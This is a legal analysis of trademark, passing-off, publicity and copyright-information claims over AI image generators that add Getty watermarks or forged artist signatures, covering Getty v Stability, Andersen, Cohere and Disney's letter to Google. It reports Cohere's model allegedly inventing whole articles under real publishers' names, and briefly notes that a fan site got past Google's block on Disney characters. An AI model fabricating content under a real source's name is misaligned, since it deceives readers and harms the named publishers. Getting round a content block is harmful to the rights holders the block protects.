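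Getty wanted the judge to consider only what was on the screen when the watermark appeared. She instead took the broader approach that Stability preferred and considered everything likely to be in the user's mind, including what they had seen earlier. She accepted that DreamStudio users knew they were on Stability's website and that an AI model was making the pictures. Her finding of confusion is stronger because she reached it after considering this wider context. A user can know that Stability's software made a picture without knowing whether Getty had agreed to take part.

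Stability also showed one of Getty's witnesses a page on Getty's own website with photographs from a technology show, one of which included a sign with the words "intel ai". The witness agreed that no visitor to the site would think they were dealing with Intel. The judge found the comparison unhelpful because the context was so different. The Intel sign was part of the photographed scene, whereas Getty's watermark lay over the generated picture, as watermarks usually do. The example would help a developer more in a case about a logo on an object, which viewers will probably take as part of the scene.

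Stability also argued that watermarks were rare. It said a user would have made many clean pictures before seeing one, so it would make no sense to conclude from a single marked picture that Getty had licensed the model. The judge replied that she did not know how rare the watermarks were, or how many pictures a typical user made before seeing one. She added that even if they were rare, a user might think Getty had licensed only some of the pictures.

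### How much garbling makes a difference

Garbling was a stronger objection, because the judge accepted that the more distorted a watermark or picture is, the more likely the average consumer is to realise that Getty had nothing to do with it. She rejected the objection only for the particular signs in front of her.

Most of the Getty pictures that the legal team had made had visible defects. Some showed the same person twice, and others had missing or extra limbs. The pictures from ordinary users were more convincing. The judge thought that the average consumer would not see obvious defects in the pictures of two temple gardens, a musician and a pair of hugging girls. Thomas Barwick, a professional photographer whose firm was one of the claimants, said that he had seen nothing he would confuse with a real image. The judge gave this little weight because he had a trained eye.

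The photographer's name beneath Getty's was illegible even in the clearer pictures. Stability argued that this would alert viewers, since the name on a real Getty preview is always readable. Getty's witness conceded that customers might be surprised, but added that they were busy people who missed a great deal. The judge thought users might not remember that a photographer's name was supposed to be there. None of the Reddit users who discussed the watermarks had shown interest in the photographer's name.

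The position of the watermarks also counted against Stability, because they generally appeared in a banner like Getty's, towards the lower right of the picture. A viewer who recognised the banner might not examine each letter. Newer generators are better at lettering, so developers whose models still draw watermarks will probably find it harder to rely on garbled text.

### Confusion after the user has chosen the service

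English law does not require confusion to occur before a sale, so users could still be confused even if, as Stability argued, they saw the watermarks only after choosing the service. For example, a mark on a wine cork can identify the maker even though the buyer does not see it until the bottle is open. Under *Iconix*, the question is whether people would realistically encounter the sign in that way, and the judge held that seeing a watermark on one's own screen was realistic.

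Courts usually justify this rule by pointing to confusion among third parties, such as someone who admires a friend's watch, because the buyer generally knows where the goods came from. In Getty's case the person at risk of confusion was the customer, which makes the decision slightly unusual but also weakens Stability's objection. DreamStudio users bought credits and could keep buying them, so a watermark that appeared after one purchase could influence the next.

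### Pictures that users throw away

Getty also argued that the relevant consumers included people who saw the pictures without using the generator. It suggested that a user might show a marked picture to a friend or colleague, or that a skilled person might install the model for somebody who knew little about it. The judge rejected this argument because Getty had not included it in its formal statement of case and there was no evidence that either situation was common.

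She also thought sharing was unlikely, since people who want an attractive picture do not usually pass on one with a watermark across it. The users who shared marked pictures on Reddit were mostly pointing out how strange the watermarks were. Getty had itself argued that users would throw such pictures away, which was hard to reconcile with the suggestion that they would share them.

This reasoning depends on the watermark spoiling the picture. A small signature in the corner of a painting, or a logo on a running shoe, may look like a deliberate detail, so users have less reason to discard the picture. The fan who received the caricature signed "Jason Seiler" thought it worth sending to Seiler. Unlike a DreamStudio user, people who receive such a picture may not know that it came from a generator, which makes it easier for them to believe that the named artist drew it.

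When Stability asked for permission to appeal, it relied on the discarded pictures in its argument about the double purpose of a watermark. The High Court of Justice pointed out that the argument lacked evidence. The argument also separates two purposes that are connected, because a watermark spoils the picture so that the viewer will pay the business it names. The trial judge had already said that familiarity with this system would strengthen the impression that Getty had rights in the picture. How long users keep the picture does not affect whether they formed that impression.

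Stability's other criticisms of the judge's findings about consumers also failed. It argued that AI users would pay close attention, but she had already found that some did. It also argued that treating the watermark as a statement of commercial origin would be illogical. She replied that this argument credited the average consumer with too much analysis and, again, had no supporting evidence. Stability's different interpretation of the October 2022 message was not enough, because it had to show that no reasonable judge could have read the message as she did.

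### The American ruling

Stability raised similar objections in California. Its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Complaint* (2025) argued that Getty had not alleged any plausible confusion. It described the case as essentially about copyright and called the other claims "underbrush" to be cleared away. According to Law360, Stability argued at the April 2026 hearing that garbled pictures did not support Getty's claims.

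The US District Court for the Northern District of California let the trademark claim continue based on three groups of allegations. Getty said it had used its mark in the United States since 1995 and had invested heavily in it. It said Stability's pictures competed directly with its own, and customers were turning to generated images instead of buying stock photographs. It also identified several users who had reported distorted Getty watermarks. Judge Thompson concluded that people who saw such pictures "might be confused to some extent".

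That is much weaker than the English finding because it concerns allegations that Getty has yet to prove. Judge Thompson mentioned the eight factors but did not analyze them, explaining that courts usually need a full record to do so. She did not divide users into groups or decide how garbled a watermark could be before confusion became unlikely. LexBlog draws the more limited lesson that a distorted mark on a competing product can support a claim at this stage without evidence of actual confusion.

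Some of the English evidence would be useful if the Californian case reached trial. The strength of Getty's mark and the competition between generated pictures and stock photographs would favour Getty. Stability could point to the misspellings, users' knowledge of AI and the absence of any intention to trade on Getty's name. The October 2022 message may be more persuasive in California than it was in London because the writer was an American user. However, the watermark in question was iStock's, and Getty would still have to persuade the court that the writer was confused rather than suspicious.

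## False endorsement and false designation of origin

Unlike Getty, most illustrators have no registered trademarks, so in the United States they would have to rely on section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, which covers false designation of origin. Getty is also suing under this section. Stability's main response was that the Supreme Court had ruled out such claims in a 2003 case about an old television series.

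### What section 43(a) requires

The section applies to anyone who uses a name, symbol or "false designation of origin" in commerce, in connection with goods or services, in a way likely to mislead people. People might wrongly think that two businesses are affiliated, or that one made, sponsored or approved what the other sells. A separate part of the section, on false advertising, covers misdescriptions of a product's qualities.

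The claimant must show that it owns a valid mark, that the defendant used the mark in commerce without consent, and that consumers are likely to be confused about the origin or sponsorship of the defendant's goods. *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (McMahon, 2025), a ruling by a federal judge in New York, applied the same test to registered marks. Registration mainly helps with the first requirement, because courts presume that a registered mark is valid. Someone who relies on an unregistered name has to prove that the public associates it with them.

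When a well-known person claims false endorsement, American courts treat the person's identity as the mark and ask how well the defendant's likely customers know it. This could help an illustrator like Jason Seiler. Most Americans may never have heard of him, but people who use an app to make caricatures are more likely to have.

False endorsement is easiest to see when nobody could be confused about who made the goods. In 1988 Frito-Lay broadcast a radio advertisement for tortilla chips in which a singer imitated Tom Waits, who was known for refusing to do commercials. Listeners might have thought Waits was recommending the chips, even though they would not have thought he made them. The federal appeals court for California and other western states upheld the finding of false endorsement in 1992.

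A signature on a picture can mislead people about who made it. The novelist Stephen King won a false attribution case in 1992 against a company that called its film "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man". King had no part in making the film, and it had little in common with his short story of that name. The federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against the title, but let the company say that the film was "based upon" the story. King's case is a close precedent for a forged signature, except that the film company chose to use his name.

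### Missing credit and false credit

In the 1940s, Twentieth Century Fox commissioned a television series, *Crusade in Europe*, based on Dwight Eisenhower's book about the Second World War. Fox did not renew the copyright on the series, so anyone could then copy it. In 1995 a small company, Dastar, bought tapes of the series, cut it to a little over half its length, gave it a new title and sold it on video as Dastar's own product. Fox complained that not crediting the original makers was a false designation of origin.

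In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox*, the Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods means "the producer of the tangible goods that are offered for sale", not the author of the ideas or expression in them. Dastar had produced the videotapes, so its name on the box was accurate, regardless of who had made the original films.

One reason was that copyright is supposed to expire. If a copier had to credit the original author forever, trademark law would preserve some of the control that copyright law had ended. The Court also worried that sellers could be sued for leaving out a creator's name, and also for including it if buyers took the name to mean that the creator approved of the product.

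*Dastar* therefore usually bars complaints about missing credit. An illustrator who complains that a generator was trained on her drawings without crediting her may have a copyright claim, but is unlikely to have one under section 43(a). Her complaint is called reverse passing off because she accuses the developer of presenting her work as its own.

If an image generator puts an artist's name on a picture she never drew, her complaint is false credit, which is ordinary passing off. *Dastar* does not usually bar that claim. The Court's concern about perpetual copyright hardly arises, because she is trying to keep her name off someone else's work rather than to stop anyone copying her own.

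### The Getty watermarks

Stability argued that *Dastar* applied to Getty's watermarks. It called the claim a copyright complaint "in trademark clothing" and said that a watermark is part of a picture's expressive content, which the Lanham Act does not protect. Getty replied that its claim was separate from any copying, because the distorted watermarks misled the public about the two companies' relationship.

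In April 2026, Judge Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sided with Getty. The court held that *Dastar* bars claims of reverse passing off, but that Getty was alleging passing off, since it claimed that Stability had distributed its own pictures with Getty's watermarks on them.

The distinction is sound, but the order's wording is confusing. It describes passing off as distributing one's own work "without attributing that work to the plaintiff". Read literally, that would cover any business that sells its own products under its own name. The order also describes the watermarked pictures as lacking attribution to Getty, although Getty's complaint is that they are falsely attributed to it. Judge Thompson presumably meant that Stability had attributed its own work to Getty. LexBlog's commentary is clearer, describing passing off as a case where the defendant's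 product falsely implies an affiliation with the claimant.

Stability's argument is stronger than the order's brief treatment suggests. *Dastar* defines origin narrowly, as the producer of the goods. A photographer's name on a picture normally identifies the author of the image, not the manufacturer of the print, so on a strict reading even a false credit might not misrepresent "origin". However, section 43(a) also covers confusion about affiliation, sponsorship and approval, and a viewer who thinks that Getty licensed its photographs to Stability is mistaken about affiliation.

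A karaoke case is the most useful precedent for Stability. Slep-Tone, which makes karaoke tracks, sued a business over unauthorised copies that displayed its trademark on screen when played. In 2017 the appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Thompson held that *Dastar* barred the claim, because the mark was part of the copied content and Slep-Tone had not alleged any confusion about who had produced the new digital files. Judge Thompson distinguished the case because Getty had alleged the relevant kind of confusion.

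She did not discuss another difference. Slep-Tone had recorded the tracks, so the trademark on the screen gave accurate credit, whereas Getty had nothing to do with a generated picture of a Japanese temple garden. This difference would disappear if a generator memorised a real Getty photograph and reproduced it with the watermark. The credit would then be broadly accurate, and Stability could argue that Getty's real complaint was about copying. The less a watermarked picture draws on any particular Getty photograph, the harder it is to use *Dastar* against Getty.

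The same reasoning supported Getty's claim under California's unfair competition law. Stability could not get that claim dismissed as a repetition of the copyright claim, because Getty had alleged an extra element, that many of its existing and potential clients would wrongly believe the companies were affiliated.

### Invented articles with real publishers' names

Judge Thompson cited a November 2025 decision about AI-generated text rather than images. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic*, the *Guardian* and Vox Media, had sued Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. Cohere's Command models can look up web pages before they answer. According to the publishers, if a user turned that feature off and asked for a particular article, Command would often make up the whole text and present it under the real publisher's name.

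Putting a publisher's name on an article that Cohere's model invented resembles putting a Getty watermark on an invented scene, and Judge McMahon called the publishers' complaint "a classic passing-off claim". Cohere argued that trademark law should not apply to "communicative products" such as written answers. McMahon replied that *Dastar* only prevents claimants from protecting their content through a claim of reverse passing off, which alleges that someone presented the claimant's work as their own.

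She also went further than Judge Thompson on what counts as use in commerce. Cohere argued that its customers pay for access to the model rather than for particular answers, and that each answer is unique and seen by only one user. Stability could make a similar argument about its images. McMahon thought it was enough that Cohere displayed the publishers' names to people using its free online trial, since the trial was meant to win paying customers. She also accepted that false attributions could take business from the publishers, because readers who trusted an invented article would have less reason to visit the real website.

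Cohere pointed out that the publishers had not identified any real customer who was confused. McMahon did not require one at this stage, partly because Cohere did not dispute that the names in the answers were indistinguishable from the registered marks. The publishers' case is easier than Getty's in this respect because a language model can spell *The Atlantic* perfectly, while early versions of Stable Diffusion could not reliably spell "Getty Images".

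She found confusion plausible partly because the publishers had announced that they were licensing their articles to other AI companies, so a reader might assume that Cohere had a licence too. That reasoning could apply directly to Getty.

Cohere's last defence was nominative fair use, which lets a business use someone else's trademark to refer to the owner's real product. For example, a garage can advertise that it repairs BMWs. Cohere said it was only identifying the articles that users had asked for. The publishers answered that, on this logic, any company could use Chanel's name to "identify" handbags that Chanel had not made. McMahon agreed with the publishers and doubted that the defence applied, but left the final decision for later. The defence looks equally weak for a watermark the user did not request, because it does not refer to any real photograph.

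The comparison with pictures is imperfect, because Cohere's users had asked for an article from a named publisher. The closest equivalent would be a user who asks for Getty's photograph of a particular football match and receives an invented one with Getty's name on it. If a user asks only for a temple garden, without mentioning Getty, it is harder for the developer to blame the user for Getty's name appearing, but the user is perhaps also less likely to rely on the name.

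McMahon's decision, like Judge Thompson's, came on a motion to dismiss, and courts in California do not have to follow it.

### Midjourney's list of artists

In their first complaint in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, some of the artists alleged that the image generator Midjourney violated their right to control commercial use of their names. After Judge Orrick dismissed that claim in October 2023, Sarah Andersen, Gerald Brom, Julia Kaye, Karla Ortiz and Grzegorz Rutkowski brought a false endorsement claim instead.

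The five artists relied on a list of 4,700 artists that Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had posted on Discord, the chat platform where people used the generator. They alleged that the list included their names and that Holz promoted it as a guide to the styles Midjourney could produce. They also alleged that Midjourney had used their names in connection with users' pictures in its online "showcase".

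Midjourney first argued that the list was not false. It said that the artists did not deny that the generator could recognise their styles, and that naming somebody does not imply their approval. Midjourney also wanted the judge to read another of Holz's messages, which said that the names had come from Wikipedia and *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game known for its illustrations. That message would have given readers less reason to think that the artists had agreed to take part.

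In August 2024 Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the claim proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*, 2024). He would not use the additional message to reject the artists' account, because the two sides disagreed about what the conversation meant. Even if the list was not enough by itself, the artists could also rely on the showcase. He left the question of whether a reasonably careful consumer would have been misled to a later stage, when there would be evidence.

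Judge Orrick also postponed a decision on free speech. Under a test from *Rogers v. Grimaldi*, a case about a film title, the artistic use of a name is generally lawful unless it has no artistic relevance or explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content. He thought it was unclear whether promoting a commercial image generator counted as artistic use. A developer would find it even harder to apply this test to an unprompted signature, because nobody meant to express anything by it.

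The artists may have difficulty proving endorsement. A list of 4,700 names looks more like an index than a set of agreements, and a user might well realise that no start-up had negotiated with that many artists. Midjourney could also argue that the list was truthful comparative advertising, a possibility that Judge Orrick left open. The showcase seems more promising for the artists, because a visitor who saw one artist's name with an attractive picture on the company's own website might think that the artist had agreed to take part.

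Promoting a service with artists' names is different from producing a picture with an artist's name on it, and a company could stop doing the first while its generator kept doing the second. Holz chose to publish the list, so there is little doubt that Midjourney used the names, and the dispute is about what people took them to mean. An unprompted signature has a clearer meaning, because viewers will probably think the artist made the picture, but it is harder to decide who used the name. *Andersen* is therefore of limited help to someone in Seiler's position, unless the developer displays a falsely signed picture in its own showcase and so publishes the false credit itself.

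The five artists also claimed their styles were protected as trade dress. They argued that CLIP, a component that connects words with visual features, works as a "trade dress database" from which Midjourney can recreate each artist's look. Judge Orrick let this claim proceed too, although he acknowledged that, according to a leading textbook, courts have almost always refused to treat an artist's style as a trademark. He said nobody could own "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings", but the combination of features each artist had described might be protectable.

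On this claim, the artists sought to hold Midjourney vicariously liable for pictures its users had made, which requires something like joint control of the infringing product. Judge Orrick found it sufficient, at this stage, that Midjourney had allegedly built CLIP into its generator and marketed artists' names as a key feature of its prompts. Vicarious liability may therefore be more realistic against developers who encourage users to type in particular names, but it is of little use against a developer whose model adds a name the developer never advertised.

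No later ruling on these claims appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the artists have yet to prove them.

### Google's logo on Disney's characters

A provider's own logo can also lead to a complaint of false endorsement. On 10 December 2025 Disney's lawyers sent Google a letter demanding that it stop copying Disney's films and characters. The letter is mostly about copyright, and Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025), which is based on a copy of it, does not mention trademarks. But the letter also objected to the logo of Gemini, Google's AI service, on generated pictures of Disney characters. ARY News' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google over 'massive' AI copyright infringement* quotes a passage from a *Variety* report saying that the logo falsely implied that Google's use of the characters was "authorized and endorsed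 by Disney".

This is almost the reverse of Getty's situation. The Gemini logo is accurate, since Google's software did make the picture. If Disney were complaining only that Google had put its own name on Disney's creations, *Dastar* would be a serious obstacle. The endorsement allegation avoids that problem because it concerns what viewers would believe about the two companies. Viewers might think a picture of Elsa from *Frozen* with Google's logo in the corner came from a partnership.

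That belief was plausible. The day after the letter, Disney announced a deal with OpenAI. Lang reported for the animation website Cartoon Brew that the deal would let users generate more than 200 Disney characters. People who had heard that one AI company had a licence could easily assume that Google had one too.

Google's logo adds little to Disney's case for false endorsement. The character creates most of the suggestion of a partnership, which would remain if Google removed the logo. An unlabelled picture might even be worse for Disney, because some viewers could think Disney had drawn it. Holding the logo against Google would also discourage companies from adding labels that help viewers recognise AI images. In *Dastar*, the Supreme Court worried about sellers who face a lawsuit whether or not they include a name, and that concern seems relevant here. Disney would have a better argument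 if Google had put its logo next to Disney's, as companies do in joint advertising.

No court has considered the allegation. A cease-and-desist letter has no legal force by itself, as Android Authority's *Disney tells Google to stop using its characters in AI images* (2025) pointed out, but if the sender later sues, it can be evidence that the recipient was warned. Google's public reply mentioned its "longstanding and mutually beneficial relationship" with Disney and the controls it offers to copyright owners, but did not address the logo.

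The letter had a practical effect. By early 2026 Google was blocking prompts for Disney characters in Gemini and its image model, Nano Banana, according to Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation*. The block was incomplete. Haughton's *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise* reported that a Disney fan site could still generate some of the characters. Google may eventually pay for a licence instead. MediaPost cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that the rights to a single character could cost it around $40 million. A licence would remove the complaint about the logo because the suggestion of Disney's approval would be true.

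### Passing off in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of section 43(a), so a person or business without a registered trademark would normally sue for passing off. The claimant must prove goodwill (the power of its name or reputation to attract customers), a misrepresentation by the defendant, and resulting damage.

The High Court extended passing off to endorsements in *Irvine v Talksport* (2002). A radio station had sent potential advertisers a brochure with a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine, altered so that he appeared to be listening to a radio marked "Talk Radio" instead of holding a mobile phone. The judge held that Irvine had to prove he had a significant reputation at the time, and that a significant part of the station's market would have understood the picture to mean that he endorsed the station. He proved both. The harm was partly financial, because a well-known driver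 can charge for an endorsement.

In *Fenty v Arcadia*, liability for using a celebrity's image depended on context. The clothes shop Topshop sold a T-shirt with a photograph of the singer Rihanna, whose surname is Fenty, under a licence from the photographer but not from her. In 2015 the Court of Appeal confirmed that English law gives celebrities no general right to control their image, and that selling a T-shirt with a famous face on it is not automatically passing off. Rihanna won because Topshop had publicised its connections with her and the photograph looked like publicity for her recent album, so many fans would have thought she had approved the shirt.

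Under this approach, an artist would have to show that people took her name as a sign of her involvement. It would not be enough that a picture contained her name or resembled her work. A convincing signature in the corner of a painting probably meets the requirement, since people usually understand a signature to mean that the artist made the picture. The appearance of her name in a list of 4,700 styles might not meet it.

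Getty claimed passing off in its English case, but the judge did not decide the point. Her findings about confusion over licensing would have helped Getty. However, passing off requires people to be deceived, and wondering whether there is a connection is not enough. The American user who wrote to Getty in October 2022 may only have been wondering.

Foreign artists face an additional problem, because a claimant must have goodwill in the UK, which requires customers there and not just a reputation. Seiler could not sue successfully in London merely because people there recognised his caricatures, but he might be able to if British magazines had commissioned them.

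It is also unclear whether the developer has made the misrepresentation if the user who receives the picture is not fooled. Someone who typed the prompt knows that Seiler did not draw the caricature, but a later buyer may not. English courts can stop a trader from supplying an "instrument of fraud", something that will inherently deceive people who later encounter it. In *British Telecommunications v One in a Million* (1998), the Court of Appeal applied this principle to dealers who had registered web addresses containing the names of well-known companies such as Marks & Spencer. An artist could argue that a picture with a convincing forged signature is similar. But the dealers had chosen the names deliberately, hoping to sell the addresses to the companies or to others. A developer whose model produced a forged signature by accident would say that the picture became deceptive only when somebody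 offered it as the artist's work.

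## Forged signatures: name, authorship and copyright-information claims

Suppose Nora Bell, an illustrator in Los Angeles, draws caricatures for American and British magazines. Tom Price, who has never heard of her, asks a hosted generator for a caricature of his boss as a sea captain. The generator returns a picture with the signature "Nora Bell" in the bottom corner. Price posts it on social media to wish his boss a happy birthday. Bell has never seen the picture, but some of her readers congratulate her on it.

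Several kinds of law deal with false names on pictures, but most of the claims Bell could bring fail on these facts, because Price is not selling anything and neither he nor the developer meant to forge a signature. Her claims would be stronger if Price sold prints, or if the developer kept supplying pictures with her name on them after she complained.

### Bell's signature as a trademark

Bell may find it easier than a novelist would to show that her name is a valid mark. The US Patent and Trademark Office normally refuses to register an author's name that has appeared on only one book, but since *In re Wood*, a 1983 decision of its appeal board, it has accepted an artist's name on original works of art without evidence of a series.

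American courts heard complaints about false artistic credit long before image generators existed. In *Galerie Furstenberg v. Coffaro* (1988), a gallery that dealt in Salvador Dalí's prints sued people it accused of selling counterfeits, and a federal judge in New York let it pursue a Lanham Act claim. Katrina Geddes lists other examples in *The New Art Forgers* (2025). In 1976 Monty Python obtained an order against the broadcaster ABC, which was showing heavily cut versions of the comedy group's programmes. In 1980 a court held that it would be false to present the thriller writer Ken Follett as the principal author of a disputed book, but let the publisher keep selling it with an accurate credit.

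Geddes also lists people who lost a credit they deserved, such as an actor whose name a film distributor replaced with somebody else's. Since *Dastar*, those cases have been much less useful than cases about a wrongly added name, such as *King v. Innovation Books*, Stephen King's dispute over *The Lawnmower Man*.

*Furstenberg* would be a close precedent if Price sold prints, but his birthday greeting is not use in trade. The host is a more plausible defendant if Price paid for the picture. Under the English court's reasoning in Getty's case, the host itself may have used the signature, although Bell's name would be much harder to find in the training data than Getty's banner.

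Bell would also have to choose carefully whose confusion to rely on. Price cannot be confused about an illustrator he has never heard of. The people at risk are her readers, who see the picture later and do not know that a generator made it. The English judge refused to consider such viewers partly because Getty had left them out of its statement of case, so Bell should include them in her claim from the start.

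### The right of publicity

Section 3344 of California's Civil Code suits Bell better because it expressly covers signatures. It applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without consent, either on products or to advertise or sell something. Bell would not have to show confusion. Illinois, where Jason Seiler lives, has a similar statute that also lists signatures.

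The section covers prints for sale but not Price's post, because a birthday greeting is neither a product nor an advertisement. Price would probably be acting knowingly if he noticed the signature and understood that it was a person's name. If he took it for decoration, he would have a reasonable defence until Bell wrote to him.

It would be harder to prove that the developer acted knowingly. Its engineers may know that the model sometimes adds signatures to pictures, but not that it adds Bell's. A complaint with examples would weaken that defence for later pictures, especially if the developer could easily have checked for the name.

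California courts also recognize a common-law version of the right, which does not require knowledge. The claimant must show that the defendant used her identity to its advantage without her consent, and that this harmed her. The developer would argue that it gained nothing from a stray signature. That argument is good for a Getty banner, which spoils the picture, but weaker for a signature in the corner, which can make a caricature look like professional work.

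Bell must show that the name refers to her. A model trained on thousands of signatures could join a common first name to a common surname, and the result might match the names of several real illustrators by chance. Her claim would be stronger if the lettering looked like her signature or the drawing resembled her work. In the first *Andersen* complaint, the artists' publicity claim failed because they had not explained how any defendant had used their particular names to advertise or sell anything.

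Federal copyright law can override a state publicity claim that is really about copying. It is unlikely to override Bell's claim, because she objects to her name appearing on a picture that copies none of her drawings.

### The right not to be named as the author

Moral rights protect an author's personal connection with her work, whoever owns the copyright. They often include a right to stop people from naming her as the author of something she did not make, which is what Bell wants to do.

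The US Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 (VARA) gives this right to the author of a "work of visual art", which Geddes explains is defined very narrowly. The definition covers a painting, drawing, print or sculpture that exists as a single copy or in a signed edition of no more than 200, and a photograph only if the photographer made it for exhibition. Bell must be the author of such a work, and the falsely signed picture must also be one. Bell might qualify through her original drawings, but not through the printed magazines. Price's post does not qualify, because the Act excludes electronic publications.

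Even a single print on paper would probably fall outside VARA. The Act excludes any work that copyright does not protect, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that US copyright requires a human author. A picture generated from a one-line prompt probably has none, so VARA is least useful against forgeries made with little human effort.

Section 84 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 is much broader. It gives a person the right not to have an artistic work falsely attributed to them, expressly or by implication, so a signature is enough. Bell would not need a trademark or the British goodwill that passing off requires. Unlike the Act's other moral rights, section 84 is not limited to copyright works, so it should cover a generated picture even if nobody owns copyright in it. The right lasts until 20 years after the person's death.

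The politician and diarist Alan Clark relied on the section in *Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998), after the *Evening Standard* published parodies of his diaries. The column named its real writer, but the judge found that a substantial number of readers would still think Clark had written it. A correction had to be as clear and forceful as the false attribution to cancel it out. A small "AI-generated" label might therefore not counteract a convincing signature.

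Bell's main difficulty in the UK is showing that section 84 covers what each defendant did with the picture. A person infringes by issuing copies to the public or exhibiting the picture in public, even without knowing that the attribution is false. If Price sold prints in Britain, he could infringe without having noticed the signature. Posting a picture online may not count as exhibiting it, because section 77, which gives artists a right to be credited, lists exhibiting a work and communicating an image of it to the public as separate acts. Of these two acts, section 84 mentions only exhibition for artistic works.

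The developer is less likely to commit these acts, because it sends the picture to one customer. A business can also infringe by selling or distributing a falsely attributed copy, but only if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the attribution is there and is false. Knowing in general that a model signs pictures might not be enough, but a host that inspects every finished picture would find it harder to deny knowledge. No English court appears to have applied section 84 to a generated picture.

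### False copyright information

Artists and photo agencies in the United States may also have a claim under section 1202 of US copyright law, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The section protects "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, its author's name and the copyright owner's name. Section 1202(a) prohibits providing or distributing false information of this kind, and section 1202(b) deals with removing or altering it.

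Section 1202(a) requires that the defendant know the information is false and intend to induce, enable, facilitate or conceal copyright infringement. In its written answers to the judge's questions before the April 2026 hearing, Getty Images (2026) accepted both requirements and argued that it had met them. It said that Stability knew how easily its model produced Getty's watermark and had done too little to prevent it. Getty inferred intent from Stability's conduct as a whole, saying that Stability had deliberately downloaded millions of Getty's photographs, trained a model on them and carried on after Getty sued.

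Stability replied that producing the watermarks was not enough to support the claim unless it intended to help infringement, according to the Daily Journal's *Stability AI challenges Getty copyright claim over watermark intent standard* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed. Judge Thompson found that Getty had adequately alleged knowledge but nothing to suggest that Stability added the watermarks to help infringement.

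She relied partly on Getty's apparent concession that the watermarks were accidental. Getty had disputed this reading of its complaint in its written answers. It said that the passage about overfitting explained only why the model sometimes reproduced whole photographs, and it wanted to leave the question of why the model put watermarks on new pictures to the evidence-gathering stage. Even if that is what the complaint meant, the claim still fails without alleged facts from which the judge could infer the required intent.

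Judge Thompson contrasted the case with *Splunk v. Cribl* (2023), in which the defendant had allegedly copied source code and added information naming itself as the owner. A false notice like that hides the copying, whereas a Getty watermark is more likely to expose it. Reddit users worked out from the watermarks that Stability had trained on Getty's pictures. Getty might do better to argue that the watermarks encouraged users to think the pictures were licensed, but it would still have to show that Stability intended this.

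The judge also cited a 2026 decision about Shutterstock, another stock-photo company. The federal appeals court in New York upheld judgment for Shutterstock on a photographer's section 1202 claims because he had not shown the required state of mind, as the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc* explains.

Getty had also cited cases about removed information, but Judge Thompson held that section 1202(b) requires a different analysis of intent, which LexBlog calls a lower standard. In *The Intercept v. OpenAI*, a New York judge found that OpenAI's choice of software to extract text from websites could meet the first mental requirement, because OpenAI knew that the software would drop authors' names and titles. But Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed a removal claim over art used to train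 Meta's AI, though the artist may try again.

There is no public sign that Getty repleaded the claim by the May 2026 deadline. In mid-July, the April ruling was still the newest entry on the case at ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright lawsuits. This is weak evidence, since the blog may not list every filing. The Northern District of California's *Case Management and Scheduling Order* (2025) set a jury trial for January 2028, and the deadline for gathering factual evidence was 18 September 2026. Getty may have found something about intent by then. However, internal messages from the English trial show Stability's staff trying to remove watermarks, which is evidence against intent.

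Bell would face the same problem with intent. She might also struggle to identify an infringement that the signature was meant to help or hide. Getty could point to its claim that Stability had unlawfully copied its photographs for training. If Bell could not make a similar claim, a false signature alone would not satisfy section 1202(a).

### Signatures that spell no name

Many generated signatures are scribbles. They caused a public dispute in late 2022 over Lensa, a Prisma Labs phone app that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into portraits, many of which looked like paintings. In December the artist Lauryn Ipsum posted cropped Lensa portraits with smudged marks in the corners, which she took to be the remains of real artists' signatures. Prisma replied that its portraits were not replicas of any particular artwork.

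The scribbles were good evidence that the training data included many signed pictures, but a generator can blend many signatures into a new shape, so they didn't show that Lensa had copied a portrait from somebody's painting and left part of the signature in. A scribble also doesn't show whether the artists had given permission or whether the training pictures were still in copyright, since painters who died centuries ago signed their work too.

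Bell would normally have no claim over a scribble, because each of her claims depends on the mark identifying her. A scribble does not use her name under section 3344 or attribute the picture to her under section 84. A scribble that names no author is also hard to call false copyright information.

An illegible signature can still identify someone. Many real signatures are hard to read, and people recognise them by their shape. An artist with a distinctive monogram might have a claim over a mark that spells no word. The rest of the picture also matters, because a scribble beneath a caricature in Bell's style might make her readers think of her.

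An expert could investigate by generating several hundred pictures from the same prompt, each from different starting noise. If the mark kept appearing in almost the same shape, the model would probably have memorised one artist's signature, which the expert could then compare with Bell's. If the shape varied, the model would more likely have learned no particular signature.

### Should Congress restore attribution claims?

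Geddes, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that American law gives artists too little protection against false credit. In 2023 the illustrator Tomer Hanuka found 400 AI-generated images in his style for sale under his name. The same year, the writer Jane Friedman found books on Amazon that falsely named her as the author. Amazon refused to remove them because she had not registered her name as a trademark, and did so only after she went to the press.

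Geddes wants Congress to reverse *Dastar* by defining "origin" in section 43(a) of the Lanham Act to include the author of a copyrighted work. This change would help artists whose names appear on pictures they did not make. Artists may also want credit when a developer trains on their work, but Geddes would handle that by requiring developers to disclose their training data. A general duty to credit influences would be almost unlimited, since every painter has learned from others.

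Geddes builds her main argument on the legal scholar Greg Lastowka's view that an author's name works much like a trademark. Readers use the name to predict what a book will be like, and authors have a reason to write good books because they benefit from their reputations. On this view, it is strange that a book's printer can sue over a false designation of origin when its author cannot, since readers care far more about the author. Geddes adds that artists need legal protection more now that anyone with an image generator can imitate them convincingly in seconds, which few people could do before.

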